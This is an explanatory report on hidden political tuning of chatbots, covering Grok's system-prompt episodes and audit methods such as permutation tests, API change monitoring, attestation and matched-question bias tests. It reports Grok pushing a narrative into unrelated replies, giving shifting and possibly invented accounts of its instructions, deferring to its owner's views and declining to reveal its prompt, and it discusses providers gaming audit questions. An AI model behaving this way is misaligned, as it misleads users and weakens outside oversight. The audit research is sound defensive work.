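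The replies went on for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and had apparently stopped by Thursday. Late that evening, xAI issued a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on Wednesday, nearly two days earlier. It said the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process.

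xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised stricter checks on changes and a round-the-clock team to watch Grok's answers. VentureBeat notes that the company did not name the employee, release the altered text or explain how one person had avoided the review.

The wording people usually quote came from Grok itself. In the version the AI Futures Project reprints, the instruction was to accept the narrative as real and bring it up "even if the query is unrelated". The group cautions that Grok may have made this up, and that the change may have been in a tool connected to Grok rather than in the prompt.

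That caution is justified because Grok's explanation changed. Its answer to Fortune (2025) was that its "creators at xAI" had directed it to accept the claim. After the company published its own account, Grok's answers attributed the change to "some rogue employee". Since Grok can search X, it may have been repeating whatever explanation was circulating there. The quoted text matches what Grok did, but it would also match if the model had made up an instruction to explain its behaviour. xAI's statement is better evidence that somebody changed the prompt, because the company had no obvious reason to invent a security failure, but it is weaker evidence about who changed it.

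A few days later, Grok questioned established facts about the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may have been a side effect of the South Africa instruction, which reportedly also told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives". xAI's newly published prompt could have had the same effect, since it told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

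### Grok in July 2025

Publishing Grok's system prompt probably made the next change easier to trace. In early July, users noticed that Grok had moved to the right. It told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Fortune (2025) reported on July 8 that Lucas Hansen, a computer programmer, attributed the shift to a change xAI had made to the system prompt the day before. The prompt now included an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated.

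This change was deliberate and political but not very hidden. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and xAI published the prompt containing the new line. Publishing it helped outsiders explain the shift but did not deter xAI from making it, because Musk was openly promoting the aim.

Later on July 8 Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had accidentally reactivated old instructions. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours before the company took the bot offline. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.

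Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. Working from the published version two days after the posts, Willison, an independent programmer who studies system prompts, had guessed that the "politically incorrect" line was to blame, but xAI's investigation blamed the unpublished lines. The company had used those lines less than two months after promising that the public could review every change.

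The lines were apparently missing by accident, and posts praising Hitler had no obvious political benefit for xAI. The prompt may not have been the only cause. Willison quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who objected that a small prompt change does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. If he is right, something in Grok's training had made it unusually susceptible to such changes.

Musk seems to have thought training mattered as well. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which Musk said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, trying to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler. He wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and that the next foundation model should be much better.

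**Searching for Musk's opinion.** xAI released Grok 4 on the night of July 9. Within about a day, users including the data scientist Jeremy Howard noticed from its visible reasoning that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Howard asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*, Grok displayed a caption saying it was considering Musk's views, consulted 29 of his tweets and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel". In a screenshot described in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025), the model's reasoning included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

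Howard's result probably did not come from hidden political tuning. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced it on the first try, then asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. When he changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". Willison's best guess was that Grok "knew" xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, so it treated his opinion as a guide to its own.

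On July 15, xAI gave much the same explanation. It added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Because the prompt was readable, a sceptical outsider was able to rule out the most obvious accusation within a day, which helped the company.

**Grok 4 Heavy did not reveal its system prompt when asked.** This version of Grok 4 spends longer on each question and was then available only on a $300-a-month plan. On July 12, Willison shared a report that Howard had relayed from an anonymous user, who had asked Heavy for its system prompt. After 98 seconds, Heavy replied that it was unable to show the prompt, and it answered yes when asked whether the prompt contained an instruction not to. This contradicted a since-deleted tweet in which Babuschkin had said that xAI does not protect its prompts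 because users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

Willison later added that the refusal could be a bug in how the website displays certain formatting marks, because another user had got a prompt out of Heavy by asking for it without them. He also noted that this text could have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy might have found through a search. Willison's post includes no reply from xAI, so it remains unclear whether the company was hiding anything.

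### How far the edits moved Grok's answers

A screenshot shows only that a chatbot gave an answer once. To find out how much the prompt edits mattered, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under different prompts. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the reporters accessed Grok through xAI's API, the connection for programmers, and placed each of the company's past system prompts before the questions. This roughly recreated the public chatbot as it was on different dates.

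By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

Some answers changed a great deal. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May 16 prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the data suggested more violent incidents on the left. Its answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on July 8 to two by July 11. On July 15, xAI went back to an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

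The Times also tested the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which does not have these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison is good evidence that the prompt, not just the training, caused the public chatbot's slant. It does not show that the slant was secret, since the reporters were working from xAI's prompts.

The study can only test the prompts that outsiders have, and the July 8 episode showed that xAI's archive was missing some. Its count of questions also shows the direction of each shift but not its size. But someone could have run the same comparison within hours of a prompt change, which makes it more useful than waiting for an absurd answer to go viral. Researchers have since run a more formal statistical test on a change to Grok 4's prompt.

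### What happened to the published prompts

In November 2025, xAI still compared well with its rivals on prompt disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists published prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 on the web and on X, the Grok bot that replies to posts, and a feature that explains posts. xAI had also published the text it inserts before requests from outside programmers. OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed nothing comparable for their leading systems. Anthropic published the prompts for Claude's website and apps, but not the descriptions of Claude's tools.

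xAI then seems to have stopped updating its public archive of Grok's prompts. The GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, listed the archive as last updated on November 18, 2025, while it listed other projects as updated on September 10, 2026. The company seems unlikely to have left Grok's prompts unchanged for those ten months, since it changed them several times in two weeks in July 2025. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI's archive.

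So the published prompts were incomplete in July 2025 and almost certainly out of date by September 2026. In May 2025, DiResta wondered whether publication would be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". Publication lasted about six months, but there is no evidence that embarrassment ended it.

Even a current archive would miss a change to the model. xAI (2025) describes a "silent rollout" in the first two weeks of November 2025, when it moved a growing share of users on X, its website and its apps to early versions of Grok 4.1 without announcing it. Companies often test products this way, and xAI was measuring which answers people preferred, but a politically altered model could be released in the same way.

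xAI still publishes some material, particularly after a scandal. In July 2026, researchers found that Grok Build, its tool for writing software, was uploading users' entire code collections to the company's storage. To rebuild trust, Musk promised to delete the data and open the tool's code, and the company did release the code. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the main prompt contained no demand for secrecy, but the prompts for its helper agents included instructions not to reveal their contents to users. The release also still contained the uploading code, which was switched off but which the company could in theory turn on again without changing anything on users' computers.

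xAI has also become less open in other ways. Grokipedia, its machine-written encyclopedia, stopped reviewing proposed edits in April 2026 without telling anyone, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

### What gave the instructions away

| Episode | How it came out | How soon | Hidden political tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Absurd pictures; added words that surfaced in a reply | Unclear | Borderline, because the aim is disputed |
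| Shielding Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Visible reasoning; users who got Grok to show its prompt | Days at most | Yes, though xAI blames one employee |
| South Africa, May 2025 | The same answer to unrelated questions | Hours | Very likely, though the motive is unknown |
| "Politically incorrect" line, July 2025 | A shift to the right, explained by the prompt | A day or two | No, because xAI published it |
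| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Extreme answers | Hours | Probably not; apparently an accident |
| Searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | Visible reasoning | About a day | Probably not; no instruction found |
| Grok 4 Heavy's prompt, July 2025 | A user asked to see it | Days after release | Unknown |

A published prompt helped to explain only one of these changes, which was hardly a secret anyway. Gemini's instruction and the South Africa instruction came to light because they produced such crude output. The February instruction came to light because Grok displayed its reasoning and would repeat its prompt, a kind of openness that a company can withdraw by changing a setting.

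The speed of these discoveries doesn't show that hidden instructions are likely to be exposed, because these are only the cases that somebody noticed. An instruction that altered Grok's answers only when people asked about one country's election would not produce baffling replies to questions about baseball. The softer answers that The Decoder noticed in April 2025 may be the result of successful tuning, or may not reflect any tuning, and outsiders cannot tell which.

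### What it cost the companies

Deterrence also requires a penalty, and xAI's has been small. There seems to be no public figure for the users or revenue lost in any of these episodes, but government contracts are easier to track. On July 14, 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the award in a letter that cited Grok's antisemitic posts (Senator Warren's office, 2025, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*).

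Wired reported, according to FedScoop, that xAI had been due to sign an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the federal government, but that the plan fell through after the posts. GSA responded, also according to FedScoop, that it treats all companies equally and approves them at a pace that depends on their readiness and its own standards. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each federal agency could have Grok for 42 cents. If Wired's sources were right, the posts delayed xAI's deal by a few months, and that deal brought in almost no money directly.

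xAI remained in favour with the US government. In June 2026, Karl Bode reported on Techdirt that the Justice Department had sided with xAI in a pollution lawsuit, arguing that the company's data centre supported military operations. The company also has income that does not depend on whether people trust Grok. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, according to a SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by Willison.

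On December 1, 2026, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that New Mexico had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children and that the companies ignored warnings from staff. The lawsuit shows that a chatbot's output can expose its owner to legal action, but political tuning has no obvious victim of that kind and may not break any law.

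Google reacted more strongly than xAI did in February or May 2025. It withdrew a product feature, whereas xAI only removed an instruction. The difference fits the deterrence argument, since deterrence should work better on a company with more to lose from a bad reputation. But two companies are too few to prove the argument, and Google's pictures were so visibly wrong that it would have had to stop producing them anyway.

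Blaming an employee weakens the deterrent further. If xAI's accounts of February and May are true, the people who changed the prompts avoided public blame because the company never named them. If the accounts are false, xAI had an excuse that outsiders could not check. Either way, an owner would have learned from these episodes that getting caught means a few days of bad press, which is too little to deter anyone who values the political result.

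## A statistical test for unannounced changes in a chatbot's answers

A hidden instruction written more carefully than the ones found in Grok and Gemini would produce normal-looking answers that lean slightly further to one side. Chatbots also word their answers differently each time, so a few screenshots can't show whether anything has changed. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) proposes a black-box test, which uses only a system's answers, to estimate whether two batches of answers from different dates differ by more than chance would explain.

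Kröger and Barkett adapted the test from Levin and colleagues, who used it to check whether somebody had copied a company's secret system prompt. Levin's team compared a suspect chatbot's answers with answers produced under the known prompt. Kröger and Barkett instead compare a chatbot's answers with answers the same chatbot gave earlier.

### How the test works

An auditor writes a few questions on a sensitive topic and asks the chatbot each one k times to get baseline answers. Later, the auditor asks each question another k times.

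A separate program then turns every answer into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor averages the vectors from the first batch to get μ₁ and those from the second to get μ₂, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages:

s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ × ‖μ₂‖).

If s is 1, the averages point in exactly the same direction. The lower it is, the further apart they are.

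Two batches from an unchanged chatbot will also differ a little, so the auditor needs to know how low s could fall by chance. To find out, the auditor pools the 2k answers to each question, ignores their dates, shuffles them into two new groups of k and recalculates the similarity. After many reshuffles,

p = (reshuffles with a similarity of s or lower) / (all reshuffles).

If the chatbot has not changed, its answers do not depend on the date, and random groups will often be as far apart as the real ones. Kröger and Barkett report a change when p is below 5 percent. They shuffle the answers to each question separately, so that a difference between two questions is not mistaken for a change over time.

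Suppose an auditor asks the same question about regulation four times before a suspected edit and four times after it. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two, which measure how much an answer stresses protecting the public and how much it stresses costs to business.

| Batch | Answers (protection, cost) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (4, 1), (4, 2), (3, 1), (3, 2) | (3.5, 1.5) |
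| After | (2, 3), (2, 4), (1, 3), (1, 4) | (1.5, 3.5) |

The similarity is (3.5 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 3.5) / (3.5² + 1.5²) = 10.5 / 14.5, or about 0.72. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two groups of four. Only the real split and the same split with "before" and "after" swapped give a similarity that low. So p is 2/70, or 2.9 percent, and the auditor reports a change.

Suppose the answers (3, 2) and (2, 3) had swapped batches. The similarity would be 0.83, four of the 70 splits would be at least as extreme, and p would be 5.7 percent, which is too high to report a change. With so few answers, a single swap changes the result, so a real audit needs many more.

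### Results on edited prompts

Kröger and Barkett simulated tuning by editing system prompts because they had no real hidden instruction to work with. The altered Grok prompt of May 2025 was an obvious candidate, but xAI never released it. The researchers collected one batch of answers under an original prompt and another under an edited one. They included control pairs with identical prompts to see how often the test raised a false alarm. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five test questions for each experiment.

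In the religious experiment, the researchers added one of 20 worldviews, including Catholic, Muslim, atheist and Scientologist, to a plain prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." The questions were about religion, for example whether religious traditions should influence national laws.

The conspiracy experiment was closer to what a secretive operator might do. Each edited prompt made the model sympathetic to one of 20 political controversies but told it not to say so. Some of these controversies were false stories, such as Pizzagate, which alleged child trafficking at a Washington pizza shop. Others were real events, such as Bridgegate, the politically motivated lane closures in New Jersey. The test questions asked about general matters, such as economic inequality and national identity, and mentioned none of the controversies.

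For the third experiment, Kröger and Barkett took Grok 4's real prompt from xAI's public archive, added one instruction and reworded four others to favour a conservative Christian worldview. For instance, they instructed the model to respect "traditional family values, limited government, and faith-based perspectives" on political questions.

| Experiment | Model | Edited prompts detected | False alarms on identical prompts | Accuracy |
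|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
| Real prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

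Altogether the test detected 444 of 454 edits and raised five false alarms in 196 comparisons of identical prompts. At a 5 percent threshold, about ten false alarms would be normal.

These are very good results, but most of the edits were large and gave the model a new identity or set of beliefs. The Grok result comes from repeating the test on a single edit, so it shows that the test reliably catches that edit, not that it would catch 37 different ones.

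None of the edits resembled the instruction of February 2025, which told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Five general questions about politics and religion would probably never have triggered that instruction, so the averages would hardly have moved. An auditor therefore has to guess in advance which subjects someone might tamper with. Pooling subjects can also hide a change. If answers move left on guns and right on taxes, the shifts may partly cancel in the average.

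Kröger and Barkett tested only prompt edits. Slant can also enter through training, retrieval or altered word probabilities, and they expect some of those changes to be harder to isolate.

### Baselines and false alarms

The test can only detect a change from the baseline. If a company slants a chatbot before the auditor collects the first batch of answers, whether before or after launch, that batch already contains the slant and later batches will match it. Nobody can go back and question last year's chatbot, so somebody has to collect answers before there is any reason for suspicion. Continuing to compare new answers with the oldest batch also helps, since a slow shift might never show up from one week to the next.

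Frequent testing produces false alarms. An auditor who checks 20 topics every day at the 5 percent level will get about one false alarm a day even if nothing changes. The chance of at least one on any day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Kröger and Barkett mention this problem but simulate only one comparison for each pair of prompts.

A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 topics, the auditor would report only p-values below 0.25 percent, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent a day. The auditor would still get false alarms on around 18 days a year, and would be more likely to miss small real changes because of the stricter threshold.

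Another remedy is to repeat the test on any topic that raises an alarm, using new answers and a second set of baseline answers saved in advance. Reusing the original baseline would probably produce the same false alarm if that baseline happened to be unusual.

### Ordinary updates

A change that the test correctly detects may have nothing to do with politics. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. A company might also have shortened its chatbot's answers, fixed a bug or installed a new model. For example, the test would probably have detected xAI's silent rollout of Grok 4.1, whether or not the new model's politics were different.

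Such changes are common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each service the letter "x" through its API and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first word of its reply. They had shown with a similar reshuffling test that this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. To limit false alarms in the live monitoring, they reported only shifts far larger than a service's usual variation.

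The test detected 37 suspected changes, one of them to Grok 4 and none to OpenAI's 19 services. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so users cannot assume that a company is offering a model unchanged just because its weights are public.

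Hourly checks with this method would cost 14 cents a year at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1. But the method requires the provider to report word probabilities, and only 23 percent of the working services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for short inputs on which two possible first words of the answer are almost tied, since even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, they found eight lasting changes. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had made one of these changes by replacing a Mistral model with a completely different one.

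Asking for a reply to "x" works well for detecting that something has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change is political. Kröger and Barkett's questions are more informative because they detect changes in answers on political or religious subjects. An auditor could run the cheaper "x" test constantly and ask the political questions when it detects a change. Camargo suggests checking whether a change is concentrated in political topics. If answers about immigration change while answers about cooking and geometry stay the same, a general update is a less likely explanation. The auditor would still need matched questions about opposing political sides to tell which side the new answers favour.

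Both of Chauvin's studies monitored APIs rather than public chatbots, which can behave differently. The New York Times found that the version of Grok sold to businesses lacked the instructions that had slanted the public one, so API monitoring could have missed the prompt edits of July 2025. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to its API. Auditors who want to know what voters read therefore have to test the public chatbots.

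A provider might also recognise the test questions and keep its answers to them unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a company's reputation more than an unannounced update would.

### Why answers cannot show where a slant came from

When a chatbot's answers move to the right, the company may have retrained the model, or it may be steering an unchanged model while it writes. Camargo proves that an auditor cannot tell which from the answers alone, even after establishing beyond doubt that they have moved.

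The proof uses Camargo's steering formula, in which the operator multiplies the model's own probability P(w) by exp(λ · s(w)), but here s(w) can be any score the operator chooses. Let Q(w) be the probabilities that the operator wants users to get. The operator can set

s(w) = (1/λ) × log(Q(w) / P(w)).

The steered probability is then

P(w) × exp(λ · s(w)) = P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w).

Steering can therefore produce any probabilities the operator likes, as long as it uses only words to which the model already gives some chance. If one company steers its model to the probabilities Q, and another retrains its model to produce Q without steering, the two chatbots choose every word with the same probabilities, so no number of questions will distinguish them.

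For example, if an operator changes a model's odds of choosing "safeguard" over "burden" from 50-50 to 60-40, the result is identical to that of a model that learned those odds in training.

The proof covers only steered word probabilities, but Camargo argues that hidden prompts, retrieval and further training can also produce overlapping results. The proof also assumes that outsiders see only the answers. A leaked prompt, a copy of the original model or an inspection inside the company could reveal the cause, as happened in February 2025 when Grok displayed its instructions.

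The cause matters when somebody has to take responsibility. A regulator with only the answers would not know whether to investigate one employee who edited a prompt or a whole training team. The regulator also could not tell whether the slant was intended, because a planned slant and an unnoticed one can produce the same answers with the same probabilities.

### Proving which model and prompt are running

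Attestation is cryptographic proof that a particular model and prompt are the ones running. It could show whether the company was using the prompts it published for Grok, which publishing them did not show.

The provider runs the chatbot in a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the software loaded there, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. It then signs the hash with a key that the chip maker vouches for. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the user's software can send a fresh random number for the hardware to include in what it signs, so the provider cannot reuse an old signature. The user's software then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

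Camargo proposes a certificate of the form

R = Sign(H(weights), H(steering rules), H(sampling settings), H(serving code), time),

where H stands for the hash of each item. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a certificate that also covers the system prompt, the user's input and the answer. With something like that, a user could confirm that a given answer came from the published model and prompt.

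In July 2025, such a certificate would have exposed the instructions that Grok was using but xAI had not published. At the time, Willison recommended the simpler fix of updating xAI's public archive automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt. That would prevent an honest oversight, but a company that wanted to hide a prompt could bypass the archive.

Attesting a prompt is a little more complicated than hashing one text. The Grok prompt that the AI Futures Project reprinted is a template, with sections that appear only if the user has search or memory turned on. Because different users get different final texts, the certificate would have to cover both the template and the code that fills it in.

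Attestation would also solve some problems with statistical tests. A new model or prompt has a new hash, so an auditor would know about the change immediately, without needing a baseline of old answers or risking false alarms. Auditors could also test one version thoroughly for political slant and publish its hash, so users could check that they were getting that version.

### What attestation leaves out

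A certificate shows what is running but not whether it is fair. If a company trains a slant into a model and then attests the weights, the certificate will still be valid. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* similarly argues that a hash of code is reassuring only if it matches source code that somebody has audited and that others can rebuild exactly. A company could also attest the hash of a secret prompt, but users would learn only when the prompt changed, not what it said.

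The certificate doesn't verify parts of the system it doesn't cover. For example, if a chatbot searches the web through a separate service, the operator could remove sources there without changing the attested model or prompt.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to physical leaks of information. The method also works only on certain chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

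One alternative, proposed in *AEX* (2026), is for providers to sign a receipt for each request and answer. As evidence of the need, the paper cites a study in which 45.83 percent of the services tested failed a check of which model they were running. *FlashProve-Next* objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. Receipts could still deter deception, because a false one would be a specific, signed lie that an employee or a leaked file could expose.

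With a mathematical proof that a model computed an answer correctly, users don't have to trust the provider or the chip maker. But according to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient system that produces full proofs takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to process the prompt. It also proves the result for a simplified version of the model, whose answers can differ from those of the real model.

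### How far companies use attestation

By late 2026, companies were selling attestation mainly as a way to protect customers' data. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documentation describes how customers of its encrypted service can verify which code is running before they send anything. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it does not leak data.

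According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), OpenAI began testing a similar service on November 25, 2026. The test involves a small group of business customers, not the general public using ChatGPT. Anthropic has also explored the idea. *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, lists attestation of the running software among the guarantees a provider would need to offer. A business can use such a service to keep its documents private and still learn nothing about the political content of the model's training.

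Certificates are also still far from having a common format. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposed a standard receipt that would link a model's identity to hashes of the input and the answer. It was an individual's draft, and the March version expired in September.

Smaller providers such as NEAR AI and Phala already offer attested models to anyone. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) estimates that such providers handle at most 0.5 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software they use, and says volunteers find most of the problems. In one breach in autumn 2025, Phala had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

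Miller is mainly concerned with privacy, but the gaps also matter for political tuning, because an operator who can get around the protected environment may be able to change what runs there. Gaps were common in May 2026, according to *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested services daily. Only one of its 22 entries passed every automated check, although some of the others failed just because the service was unreachable.

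The registry also records a successful detection. On May 5, 2026, a user's software found that the model named in the service's response was not the one it had requested. The user had asked for a DeepSeek model, and the service had silently substituted one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

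## Matched questions about opposing political sides

In a matched-question test, an auditor gives a chatbot the same task for two opposing sides, such as arguing for gun control and arguing for gun rights, and compares the results. The test needs no earlier answers, so it can detect a slant that the chatbot has had since launch, which a test for changes over time cannot.

Suppose a chatbot writes three paragraphs in favour of gun control, but its case for gun rights is shorter and ends with a warning about shootings. Either answer would look reasonable alone, and the difference between them could be due to chance, since a chatbot words its answers differently each time. But chance differences should favour the left about as often as the right, so if one side keeps getting the better answer across hundreds of pairs of questions, chance probably doesn't explain it.

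### How many pairs an auditor needs

Suppose a grader decides which side got the better answer in each of n pairs, and one side wins 60 percent of them. The distance from an even split, measured in units of ordinary chance variation, is

z = (0.6 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

Researchers usually treat a z-score above about 2 as a sign that a result is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 pairs, the split is 12 to 8 and z is about 0.9. A perfectly even-handed chatbot would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. With 200 pairs, the split is 120 to 80 and z is about 2.8. An even-handed chatbot would produce a split at least that uneven in fewer than one in a hundred tests.

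It takes roughly 100 matched pairs to distinguish a 60 to 40 split from chance. A 55 to 45 split takes about 400 pairs, and a 52 to 48 split takes about 2,400. An operator can therefore hide a small slant from a small test, though a small slant also has less influence.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and they often aren't. If the 200 pairs are 50 topics with four wordings each, and the four wordings of each topic always give the same result, the auditor has only 50 independent results. Then z is 1.4, and the same 60 to 40 split could easily be due to chance.

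### The Center for AI Safety's test

Phan and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research group, built a large test of this kind in May 2026 and used it to evaluate their retraining of Qwen3-14B. They listed 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the American left and right. The pairs include people (Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan), ideas (socialism and capitalism), institutions (Planned Parenthood and the National Rifle Association) and businesses (Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel).

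Each subject goes into five request templates, such as "Argue that {entity} is {valence}", where {valence} is "good", "bad", "right" or "wrong". That makes 1,000 pairs of requests. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-part critique of Christianity covering abuse, colonialism and patriarchy, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack", offered a few narrower criticisms and pointed out that Muslims are diverse.

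A second AI model then grades the answers by checking them for 38 techniques in seven categories. The researchers based this list partly on older studies of media bias.

| Category | Example of unequal treatment |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Citing only the studies that support one side |
| Framing and emphasis | Calling the same tax an "inheritance tax" or a "death tax" |
| Linguistic manipulation | Writing that one side "noted" something and the other "claimed" it |
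| Agency and causality | Blaming one side's failures on circumstances and the other's on character |
| Sourcing and authority | Describing one source as respected and its counterpart as partisan |
| Rhetorical deflection | Meeting a criticism of one side by bringing up the other side's faults |
| Epistemic double standards | Demanding strong evidence for only one side's claims |

The grader gives two scores. For sentiment consistency, it rates the rhetoric of both answers in a pair together as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For helpfulness consistency, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The researchers average each set of ratings into a percentage.

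A model could score well on sentiment or helpfulness and still behave badly. If it hedges every answer, its tone is the same for both sides but it is useless. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, came close to this, with 48.6 percent for sentiment and only 24.4 percent for helpfulness. A model that enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks for is helpful, but each answer may be full of one-sided rhetoric, and the rhetorical tricks may differ between sides.

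| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, retrained | 61.5% | 95.1% |

CAIS concludes that no leading model scored well on both measures. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 64.7 percent across the two measures, GPT-5.2 averaged 43.0 percent and GPT-5.5 averaged 57.2 percent. Two versions of Grok had the best and worst averages among the leading models.

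The wording of the request also had a large effect. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71 percent for sentiment when asked to "argue" a position and 18 percent when asked to "tell me how" good or bad something was. A test with only one template could have made the model look either fair or badly slanted.

The scores have two limitations for detecting hidden political tuning. The sentiment score falls whichever side a model treats more kindly, so Grok 4.3's low score alone doesn't show whether it favours the left or the right. The helpfulness score doesn't measure whether a model helps both sides equally. A model that fully helps the left and only partially helps the right would score 75 percent, the same as one that gives both sides an equal mixture of full and partial help. An auditor would have to look at the results for each side separately.

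### What retraining and prompting changed

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on both goals at once because training on either alone would push the model toward one of the bad strategies. On the prompts about tone, they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so a perfectly balanced answer that told the user nothing received a reward of zero. They used no human labels for political slant. Both helpfulness and balance increased.

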